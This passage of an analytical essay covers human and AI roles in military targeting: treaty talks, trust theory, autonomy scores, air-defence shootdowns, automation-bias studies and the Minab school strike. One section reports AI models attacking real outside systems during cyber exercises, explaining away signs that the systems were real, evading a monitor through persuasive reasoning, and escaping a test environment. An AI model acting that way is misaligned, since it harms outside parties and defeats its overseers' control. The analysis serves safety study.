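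The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted to divide the work partly by target. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or that a person's presence can trigger. It would restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. A bus carrying soldiers is a lawful target only while it carries them, and an autonomous weapon could strike it after it had returned to civilian use. Under these rules, software could still fire the battery's interceptors at missiles, but a human would have to make any decision to attack people. The draft under discussion in August contained neither rule.

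The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries had proposed opening negotiations, and by September a majority of the convention's members, 70 in all, supported doing so. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition, while Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The agreement therefore creates no new legal duty for states to reserve any particular function for humans, though the existing law of war still applies to whatever weapons they use.

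### Limits set by suppliers

Companies that sell AI can limit its use by contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose and demanded that the company drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused in February 2026, and the Pentagon responded by moving to label it a supply-chain risk.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at about the same time. The wording OpenAI published bars the department from using the company's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This adds little to Directive 3000.09, since it applies only where another rule already requires a human. A supplier's limits also bind only its own customers, and a force that dislikes them can buy from another company or use a model published for anyone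 to run.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's restriction on weapons mainly by arguing that current models were not reliable enough. That argument would no longer hold if better models passed suitable tests. The objection that a machine cannot be held responsible for a death would still apply, however well the model performed.

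## Trust as a match between ability and freedom

Amodei's argument from reliability implies that better models could warrant more freedom. Abbass's account of trust is similar. He holds that a machine is trustworthy when the freedom people give it matches its ability, provided that its aims match theirs. A commander can use this as a rule for allocating functions only if she can measure ability and freedom and has good reason to be confident about the machine's aims.

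### Trust and trustworthiness

The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on organisations. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define it as the willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", expecting that party to do something that matters to the person who trusts. The definition applies whether or not that person can monitor or control the other party.

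Trust therefore differs from cooperation, which rules and threats can produce without it. An officer who launches on a machine's recommendation because her orders require it may not trust the machine at all. Predictability is not enough for trust either. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes people for bringing him bad news. His staff can predict this, so they avoid telling him bad news. A classifier that labelled every aircraft with a broken transponder as hostile would be just as predictable, but a sensible commander would not let it choose targets near an airport.

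Trustworthiness is a quality of the party being trusted. Mayer and colleagues trace it to ability in a particular domain, benevolence toward the person who trusts, and integrity, which means keeping to principles that this person accepts. Their model deals with how people perceive these qualities. Those perceptions can be wrong, so a crew may trust software more or less than it deserves.

Nine years later, Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual is uncertain and vulnerable. It separated this attitude from reliance, which is behaviour. An officer may trust the battery's classifier but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but use it anyway because she has thirty tracks to deal with. A log of how often officers accept the machine's labels therefore records reliance and is only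 indirect evidence of trust.

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can trust a machine in the full sense. Mayer and colleagues limited their definition to a party that seems to act with volition. In *Trust in AI*, a study of military command, Balis and O'Neill (2022) report the objection that narrow AI has no intentions or moral agency, so the word "trust" does not apply to it. They still use the word, but only for expectations about how an AI system will perform, without assuming anything about its motives. This definition works well for a radar classifier. Abbass includes something closer to a motive, which he calls intent and which matters more for general-purpose systems.

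### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use "calibration" for how well a person's trust corresponds to what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capability and can lead to misuse, while distrust falls short of it and can lead people to reject a useful machine. *Trusting AI*, a US Army War College study (Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues, 2023), gives an example of how calibration can fail. A classifier trained only on pictures of tanks in the desert will probably make mistakes with a tank partly covered in snow. A commander who saw it succeed in the desert and trusts it equally in a northern winter is overtrusting it, even though the software is the same.

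Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A brigade might have three image classifiers that identify vehicles correctly 60%, 80% and 99% of the time. If the commander treats them all as about 80% reliable, her trust is right on average but much too high for the first classifier and too low for the third. She may assign the same number of analysts to check each one, when most should be checking the first.

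Functional specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions instead of the whole system. The US Army's targeting process has four phases: deciding what to attack, detecting it, delivering the attack and assessing the result. Pfaff and colleagues report that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used AI mainly for detection. An officer with high functional specificity could trust that software to find objects that look like missile launchers without trusting it to decide which launcher to strike. Abbass warns that one untrustworthy function may also lead people to distrust the whole system, including the parts that work.

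Trust can also be specific to a moment, which Lee and See call temporal specificity. If jamming halves the classifier's accuracy for ten minutes, the officer's trust should fall for those ten minutes and then recover. This is hard for an officer whose screen does not show the drop in accuracy.

### Capability, opportunity and intent

Vulnerability is central to both definitions of trust. Abbass breaks it down with a formula from risk assessment:

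vulnerability = f(capability, opportunity, intent)

Capability is what the trusted party can do. A more capable party can cause more damage if it defects. Opportunity is what the trusting person allows it to do. Intent is what it aims to do, and a capable party with plenty of opportunity will not defect if its intent is good. Abbass does not specify the function f, so a commander can use the formula to decide what to examine but not to calculate a value.

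For an AI system, he equates capability with the level of automation and opportunity with the level of autonomy. The intent of a simple system is whatever its designers meant it to do, but the intent of a system that learns may change as it interacts with its surroundings. He derives four outcomes:

| Situation | Outcome | Example in the battery |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom exceeds ability | People over-rely on the AI, then distrust it when it disappoints them | The software often mislabels airliners but may fire without approval |
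| Ability exceeds freedom | The AI is trustworthy but underused, so its cost is hard to justify | The software could run an engagement but may only display tracks |
| Ability matches freedom | The AI is trustworthy and the system is balanced | The software classifies tracks well and has authority to do so |
| Intent is misaligned | People mistrust the AI, whatever its ability and freedom | The software pursues hits at the expense of protecting airliners |

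"Capability" means the power to do damage in the formula but skill at the job in the table. Software that can send a launch signal needs very little skill to destroy an airliner. Read literally, the formula implies that the crew would be less vulnerable if the software were less skilled, although poor classification is what makes it dangerous. The formula therefore describes the risk of betrayal better than the risk of incompetence. A designer worried about both should assess the machine's skill separately from its power to act, which Abbass elsewhere calls execution ability.

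### An allocation rule

The table implies a rule that a machine should have as much authority over a function as its ability at that function justifies, and only if its intent matches the commander's. The commander will mostly adjust the authority, since she can change it much faster than engineers can improve ability. If jamming spoils the classifier's results, she returns classification to the officer. If an improved classifier passes its trials, she may let it label more kinds of track without review. An e-cookie could apply the same rule during a mission.

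Matching freedom to ability improves on the comparison rule, which could give a machine a function that it and the officer both do badly. But ability and freedom have no common unit. Suppose a classifier is 97% accurate and an officer has eight seconds to veto each label. Abbass's account doesn't determine whether 97% accuracy matches that much freedom. The same accuracy might be ample for sorting supply requests and far too low near an airport. The commander therefore has to consider how severe an error would be before she can judge whether ability and freedom match.

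The two kinds of mismatch can also have very different consequences. Abbass describes underuse as a waste of money, though in a large raid it could also let missiles through. A machine with too much freedom could destroy an airliner on an ordinary day. Where that is the greater danger, a commander should match the machine's freedom to a cautious estimate of its ability, because trials can leave considerable uncertainty. For example, 40 independent trial raids without an error would still be consistent with a true error rate of 7%.

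A commander may also have good reasons to leave some of the software's ability unused. According to the responsibility argument, an officer should authorise firing even if the software would do so more accurately. That would be underuse in Abbass's scheme, but it may be worth accepting so that someone can answer for the launch.

### Scoring a machine's autonomy

The usual measures of autonomy come from robotics, and Abbass objects that researchers can apply them only after a system exists, when they are little help in designing it. He proposes starting from the functions that a mission needs. The designer gives each function a weight for how critical it is and how complex its skills are, then calculates:

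autonomy level = 100 × (total weight of implemented functions) / (total weight of all functions)

The missile-defence battery might have these weights:

| Function | Weight | Implemented in the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Detect an object | 2 | Yes |
| Classify it | 4 | Yes |
| Rank the threats | 3 | Yes |
| Assign an interceptor | 3 | Yes |
| Authorise firing | 8 | No |

The weights add up to 20, and the four implemented functions account for 12, so the machine scores 60%. With equal weights it would score 80%, because it performs four of the five functions. Abbass suggests sorting scores into low, medium and high autonomy. If "high" began at 70%, the choice of weights alone would determine whether the machine rated as high.

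Each weight also combines how critical a function is with how much technical skill it requires, and the two can differ widely. Authorising a launch is critical but takes hardly any technical skill. A designer who weighted mainly by skill might give it 1 instead of 8, which would raise the machine's score to 92%. The score depends on the number of functions listed, too. With equal weights, splitting classification into separate checks of speed, height and transponder signal would raise the score from 80% to 86% without any change to the software.

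The simple score is still useful because it makes designers list the functions and state their weights before they build anything. A commander can then dispute the 8 while the design is still easy to change.

### Neglect and interaction

Abbass refines the score with measures of how the machine performs with and without human attention. Neglect tolerance describes how well it keeps performing while its supervisor is busy elsewhere. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure it as the time before a neglected robot's effectiveness falls below an acceptable minimum. In their example, a simple robot follows a compass bearing, and its user can safely ignore it until it meets a tree or rock and waits for help.

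Interaction efficiency, as Abbass uses the term, concerns how much performance improves when a person does step in. He multiplies each function's weight (W) by its neglect tolerance (NT) and interaction efficiency (IE):

autonomy level = 100 × (sum of W × NT × IE for implemented functions) / (sum of W × NT × IE for all functions)

The third measure, neglect benevolence, comes from research on swarms, groups of robots that coordinate through local rules. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* introduced the term in an experiment in which people guided a swarm towards targets despite communication delays. They sometimes had to let the swarm settle before giving it another command. *Neglect Benevolence in human control of robotic swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) later proved that waiting can improve performance in one class of mathematical systems,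 and showed how to calculate the best moment for the next command.

Abbass applies this idea to pairs of functions that follow one another. In the battery, ranking should wait until the classifier's labels have settled, or the threats may end up in the wrong order. For each pair, he multiplies the two weights by the neglect benevolence between the functions. He then divides the total for implemented pairs by the total for all pairs. This result and the result of the previous formula each make up half of the final score.

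If every modifier equals 1, the battery still scores 60% on the second version but only about 48% on the third. The third score is lower because the missing firing function removes every pair it belongs to.

### Faults in the score

All three versions count the functions that engineers have implemented, which is closer to what Abbass calls capability than to permitted freedom. A computer that could perform all five functions but was only allowed to display information would score 100% for autonomy, despite having almost no freedom.

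The allocation rule has to apply to each function separately, as functional specificity would suggest. Equal total scores for the functions a machine performs well and those it has authority to perform would not show a match. Suppose the machine is good at the first four functions, which have a combined weight of 12, and a commander lets it classify tracks and authorise firing, whose weights also add up to 12. Both scores are 60%, but the machine has authority over the one function it cannot do well.

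In the refined versions, the modifiers also cancel out once engineers have implemented every function. The top and bottom of each fraction are then identical, so the score is 100% even if every function fails as soon as the officer looks away. Until then, the bottom includes guessed values for functions that do not exist yet, and a more pessimistic guess makes the existing machine look more autonomous. Suppose a battery's first four functions each have a neglect tolerance of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and interaction efficiency is 1 throughout. The second version gives a score of 45% if the designer guesses a neglect tolerance of 0.9 for the missing firing function, and 88% if she guesses 0.1.

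A simple fix is to divide by the score of an ideal machine whose modifiers all equal 1. The unfinished battery would then score 30%, and a finished one with a neglect tolerance of 0.1 throughout would score 10%.

Each modifier also needs to be defined so that a higher value is better. Abbass cites Olsen and Goodrich for interaction efficiency, but IE in their paper means interaction effort, which should be low. If a user can neglect a robot for 50 seconds after 10 seconds of effort, the robot takes up 17% of her time. If a worse interface requires 50 seconds of effort for the same neglect time, the robot takes up half. A designer who put interaction effort into Abbass's formula would make that function's contribution five times larger with the worse interface. The same error would occur if designers entered neglect benevolence as a settling time, because slower settling would raise the score.

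Crandall and Goodrich's *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface* uses a measure called interface efficiency, which does count as a benefit. To estimate it and neglect tolerance, they had 40 people guide robots through mazes while doing secondary tasks. Their method requires people to interact with working systems, and the results depend on how complex the surroundings are. The modifiers therefore cannot guide a function's first design, the same objection Abbass raised to the older measures. He does propose using the modifiers later, to test each function.

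Even then, neglect tolerance is an awkward basis for trust. Olsen and Goodrich found that measurements from actual use depend partly on the user's trust, because people who distrust a robot intervene sooner. An allocation rule based on those measurements could deny authority to a capable machine because its crew already distrusted it. A robot's neglect time can also improve for trivial reasons, such as driving more slowly and so taking longer to reach an obstacle.

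### When intent is only assumed

Even a machine whose freedom perfectly matched its ability could not be trusted if its intent were wrong. Anthropic published evidence on this in September 2026, in an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. According to the instructions, it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

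Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which models attacked real systems because they thought the systems were part of a simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew that interpretation, conceding that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and recklessness, in which a model pursues a task even when this could cause harm.

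In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a real security company's database. It repeatedly reasoned that its surroundings were simulated. The researchers later reran it from points in the transcript with stronger signs that the internet was real. It acknowledged possible harm more often, but stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

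Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because the names matched and it could reach the company from the exercise network. It almost never questioned this assumption. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead with the attack much less often.

Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to conceal evidence. In a narrow sense, then, the models' intent matched that of the people who set the exercise, which was to find the secret. But the models did not respect the limits on how to find it, which is closer to a lack of what Mayer and colleagues call integrity. A commander therefore needs to ask whether software will respect her limits as well as whether it shares her aims. Software that shares her aim of stopping missiles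 could still dismiss signs that a track is an airliner if those signs would prevent it from completing the engagement.

The incidents also cast doubt on the idea that a machine is safe when its ability exceeds its freedom. These models were meant to have much less freedom than ability, but the configuration error gave them more freedom than intended. Capable systems may also extend their own freedom. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had disclosed that several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment. Ability and freedom are therefore not independent, and a commander should count everything the machine can reach as part of its freedom, whatever her orders permit.

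This evidence applies to some functions more than others. The models were general-purpose systems carrying out cyberattacks on instruction, without the safeguards on Anthropic's released products, and the company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The incidents are more relevant to software that plans operations or conducts them in cyberspace than to a narrow radar classifier, which does not reason about whether it is in an exercise.

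They also give her a reason to be careful with a machine's explanations. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't. With the reasoning in view, the monitor had apparently accepted the argument that nothing was real. An officer who reads a persuasive account of why a track is hostile could make the same mistake, so the screen should let her examine the track data before she reads the explanation.

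### What tests can show about war

Anthropic's pre-release audits of its models did not reveal how serious the problem was. None had tested a cyber exercise that mixed signs of reality and simulation and offered no permitted solution. When the company then built such a test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

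These rates are not forecasts of real use, because the program running the test actively tried to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often such conditions arise in practice. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. The comparison between models is more informative, though Anthropic is cautious about ranking them precisely.

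A military exercise has the same weakness, because it is never a real war. Suppose a planning system does harm only when it thinks its surroundings are simulated. Its rate of harm is then:

rate of harm = share of cases it takes for simulations × rate of harm in those cases

If an AI system believes 60% of exercises are simulations and does harm in half of those, its rate of harm in exercises is 30%. In war, it might believe it is in a simulation only 5% of the time and do harm in half of those cases, for a rate of 2.5%. But if it explains away signs of reality as Mythos 5 did, the rate could stay at 30%. The exercise results would be identical in both cases, and no exercise can directly measure how often the system would mistake a war for an exercise.

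Anthropic warns that tests may also understate the danger, because models may recognise a test and behave better during it. It also suggests that training in simulated environments may bias models towards assuming they are in a simulation when they are uncertain. Armed forces would find this bias hard to avoid, since they too must do most of their training in simulations.

Intent also depends on training choices that a military buyer may never see. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without certain exercises in respecting boundaries, partly because employees found it more usable. The company now thinks leaving them out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. A buyer could ask for the results of both versions only if it knew that both existed.

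A commander can still learn a good deal about a system's skill from tests. Pfaff and colleagues advise commanders to observe a system in conditions like those they expect, then decide how much control to give it. That advice seems sound for detecting and classifying objects that behave as they did in the trials. To test intent, an evaluator needs to change one fact and see whether the system's behaviour changes. The battery's crew could run the same raid twice, once with obvious signs of an exercise and once without them. If the software fires more readily when the signs are present, the commander has a strong reason to withhold authority. If its behaviour stays the same, she has learned less, because it may have recognised both runs as exercises.

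Until a force has enough experience of real operations to settle the question, it should limit the machine's freedom in ways that do not depend on the machine's own judgement of where it is. A launcher that physically needs an officer's key meets this requirement, provided that someone has checked that the software has no other way to launch. An instruction not to fire without approval does not, because it works only if the software follows it.

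## How people rely on military automation

Human checks and trust-based allocation both assume that people rely on a machine about as much as its reliability warrants, which researchers call calibrated trust. A launcher key, for example, protects an airliner only if the officer declines to turn it at the right moments. The record of two American air-defence systems, Patriot and Aegis, gives this assumption little support. Patriot crews acted on false information from their machines in 2003, and an Aegis crew misread largely correct information in 1988.

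### Patriot batteries in Iraq

The US Army's Patriot system can detect, classify and engage targets with very little human help. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three airmen aboard the two aircraft.

The British Ministry of Defence described the Tornado's loss in a 2004 accident summary. The battery's software classified the returning aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew sent an electronic request for a friendly identification code and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, no link to a headquarters with a wider view of the airspace, and permission to fire in self-defence. The crew had the authority to fire, but no good way to check the software's classification first.

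Breaking Defense points out that by the time of the F/A-18 shootdown, the Army had introduced safety measures meant to put people firmly in control. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) explains how they failed. Crews kept their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody made them ready. When a false track of a ballistic missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare for a decision about whether to fire. The software was still in automatic mode, so the order led the system to fire.

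The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, thought the Army had run Patriot as if it faced heavy missile attacks. In a passage quoted by MIT Technology Review, the board called the operating protocol "largely automatic" and said the operators had learned to trust the software. But Patriot shot down only eight or nine Iraqi missiles, while friendly aircraft constantly flew within range of 62 American and allied batteries. If those batteries observed friendly aircraft a million times and misclassified them once in every 500,000 observations, the software would be extremely accurate and would still label two friendly aircraft as threats. Breaking Defense counts 11 Patriot launches, so two mistakes amount to 18% of them.

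Investigators and researchers have placed the blame differently. According to a press report listed in the AI Incident Database, the military inquiry into the F/A-18 shootdown blamed operators, including those at two batteries. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that the Army's chief of air defence worried about crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". That seems harsh on crews whom the Army had taught to trust the system. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with long experience of Patriot, describes a complex mix of human and machine failures. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, traces such accidents back to how armed forces buy systems and develop software. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado might have held fire if it had been more vigilant, but it would have needed less vigilance if the classification criteria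 had been narrower or its link to headquarters had worked.

### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the airliner had taken off only about seven minutes earlier. The ship's Aegis system tracked the aircraft and recorded its height and transponder signal. The crew had to identify it, and the captain authorised the missile launch.

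The Navy's investigators found that the recorded data showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code, but crew members had told the captain that it was descending and had sent a military code. The investigators suggested that stress and an "unconscious distortion of data" had played a large part, since the crew already expected an attack.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give a stronger version, in which Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected the answer. They treat the case as a warning about algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. This probably overstates what Aegis did. Aegis supplied correct data, but identifying the aircraft was the crew's job, and the crew seem to have misread the data rather than overruled an identification made by the system. The display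 did not help, because an operator had to compare successive height readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Ding, who also uses the Vincennes as a case, would count that as a software problem.

| Shootdown | What the machine did | What people did | Where the error arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Classified the track | Authorised firing | In the classification, which the crew could barely check |
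| F/A-18, 2003 | Tracked a supposed missile and fired | Made the launchers ready | In the false track, and in an order that had the effect of a launch order |
| Flight 655, 1988 | Recorded height and transponder signal | Identified the aircraft and authorised firing | In the crew's reading and reporting of the data |

A general instruction to trust the machine less might have saved the Tornado, but it could have made matters worse on the Vincennes, where the machine's data were the best evidence that the aircraft was harmless. Crews need to know which of a system's outputs are reliable and which are guesses.

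### Cadets and civilians with wrong advice

Nobody records how often crews rely on a machine correctly, so accidents can't show what share of that reliance is mistaken, but experiments can measure it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

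Participants looked at the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail and had to decide whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds they did ten timed ones, with seven or ten seconds for each. They gave an answer, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In some rounds they received no advice. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

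Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among those with the most knowledge. A short introductory course could therefore leave a crew more prone to automation bias than no course.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 of the 529 cadets they had invited from the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

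| | Cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of the easier AI-advised rounds | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Predicted rate of following the AI when it was wrong, adjusted for background | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Algorithm aversion" | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. The adjusted figures are more useful to a commander because they cover only rounds in which the AI was wrong. They are still considerably uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets.

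The figures on aversion look much less reliable. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted incorrect advice. But the analysis covers 516 rounds, which is nearly all the easier rounds in which cadets would have received AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% ≈ 519). It therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was already right could not switch to the AI's answer, and counting such cadets as averse to the algorithm would greatly inflate the rate.

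The civilians scored 52% in practice, about what guessing would achieve with two possible answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a well-tested source, so some of what the study counts as bias may have been a sensible response to not knowing. The cadets were better able to judge for themselves, but practice scores did not predict bias once the researchers adjusted for other differences.

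Kahn and colleagues describe the cadets as better calibrated, partly because they changed their answers 8.5% of the time for advisers described as well tested and 4.6% for the others. The civilians barely distinguished between the two kinds of adviser. The cadets' habit is useful if the descriptions are accurate. But the researchers randomised the accuracy of the advice regardless of the description, so the cadets were responding to a label, and a supplier's brochure could influence them in the same way.

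The design probably also made people perform better than they would in a headquarters, because everyone had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. The officer in the approval-only battery sees the machine's classification first and may never form a view of her own. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which independent verification was among the most effective remedies for automation bias, and their experiment included a form of it.

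The experiment also measured only errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice. It could not measure errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Many people began using AI chatbots in the three years between the two surveys. The cadets were students of about 22 working alone, not experienced staff officers with a general waiting for their answer.

Greater accuracy does not solve the problem. Lyell and Coiera, in a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when a machine was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose one classifier is wrong 10% of the time and officers catch 70% of its errors, while a better one is wrong 1% of the time and officers catch only 20%. Uncaught errors then make up 3% of all classifications with the worse classifier and 0.8% with the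 better one. The better classifier is still safer, but the officers add very little to that safety, so a commander would be wrong to count on them as a strong second check.

### What officers say they trust

Surveys reach more senior people than the West Point experiment did, but they measure attitudes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. The survey used a conjoint experiment, which presents imaginary systems with randomly varied features to estimate how much each feature affects trust. Brookings' *Trust but verify* describes Lushenko's related experiment on battlefield systems, which varied nine features to learn when service members would be willing to work with a machine.

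Kahn and colleagues summarise this research as showing that respondents in some military samples trust AI in theory but hold a "conservative understanding" of how to use and oversee it. Lushenko also found that officers may support adopting a system they do not trust, and that their moral beliefs, education and concern about an AI arms race affected their attitudes.

A headquarters might therefore use a planning tool heavily because its general fears falling behind a rival, even if none of the staff trusts it. Officers in these surveys were reacting to written descriptions, so they could not find out whether a system was worse than described. Their answers can help a designer predict which systems officers will resist before spending money on them, but they don't show whether the resistance is justified.

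### Delegating to a system with similar values

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) took up a harder version of the problem in its In the Moment programme, which concerns decisions that have no agreed right answer. Nobody can establish trust in these cases by scoring the machine's answers. DARPA (2023) defines such decisions as those on which trusted experts disagree, under uncertainty, time pressure and conflicting values.

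*DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes a research programme that began with medical triage, in which a medic short of staff or supplies must choose whom to treat first. One experienced medic may favour the most badly hurt soldier and another the one most likely to survive. Researchers identify such attributes, measure how strongly each person displays them, and build algorithms that display them to different degrees. They score how closely the algorithm aligns with the human, and plan to test how much this alignment affects people's willingness to delegate.

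As a simplified example, suppose a surgeon scores 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 for favouring the most badly injured patients. One algorithm scores 0.7 and another 0.2. If alignment matters, she should be more willing to leave triage to the first, even though a panel of experts could not say which algorithm was right.

Kitware, a contractor on the programme, says in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that its system matched human decision-makers on several attributes in the first phase, and that people gave it higher trust ratings than baseline models. Kitware has an interest in its product's success. McVay, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, reports that alignment predicted trust and that alignment on several attributes predicted delegation, but these relationships could be weak or strong. The second phase, which began in April 2025, extends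 the work to cybersecurity and to delegation with no human in the loop.

Similarity is a reasonable basis for delegation when the disagreement is about values. A surgeon who must leave a ward for an hour would choose a colleague with similar priorities, and Abbass sets much the same condition, that a machine's intent should match the commander's. But triage also depends on facts. If the algorithm misclassifies internal bleeding as a bruise, matching the surgeon's priorities will not save the patient, and may make the surgeon slower to check.

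Matching a machine closely to its commander also copies the commander's faults. A reckless officer would presumably feel most comfortable with a reckless machine. She would lose the objections a more cautious deputy might have raised, and would mistake their absence for good teamwork. Matching a machine to a surgeon also leaves out the wounded soldiers' priorities, which may differ from the surgeon's.

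### AI-supported targeting in Iran

The American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, has tested reliance on AI on a much larger scale, though without a control group. US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the system helped identify priority targets and choose weapons against them. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) adds that language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for the system.

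The scale is fairly well established. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, counts more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 strikes. But "supported" could mean that software found a missile launcher nobody knew about, or that an officer used Maven to assign an aircraft to a bunker that analysts had listed ten years earlier.

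That distinction affects one of the most repeated claims about the war. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti's sources say AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites come from lists that people have built over decades. Both accounts could be partly true, since software can rank and suggest targets that people had already identified and put on those lists.

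### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles struck an elementary school and a neighbouring pharmacy in the town of Minab. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. A preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible, according to officials who spoke to The New York Times (2026). Officers at US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Just Security reports that the building had once belonged to an adjacent Iranian base, but that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up, the watchtowers came down and a sports field was added.

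The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so every account of the cause relies on unnamed officials or reporters' own work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in March that the investigation was continuing and that the United States never targets civilians. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had a role.

Early accounts mostly blamed people rather than the software. Officials quoted in the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* thought human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who analysed the satellite photographs. He argued that AI would have been less likely to make the mistake, since even an internet search could have found the school.

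Later reports again linked the software to the strike. In July, three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In September, officials involved in the unreleased review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI was among a series of preventable failures (Torpey, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, 2026).

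*五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of these findings, reports that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about potential targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it. The article also reports that an American analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

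If these reports are right, no person or machine was responsible for checking that each target file was still accurate. The staff thought the machine was doing this necessary check, and the company that built the machine thought it was somebody else's job. A designer could not catch this mistake with any rule for comparing human and machine performance, because such a rule only applies to functions already on the designer's list.

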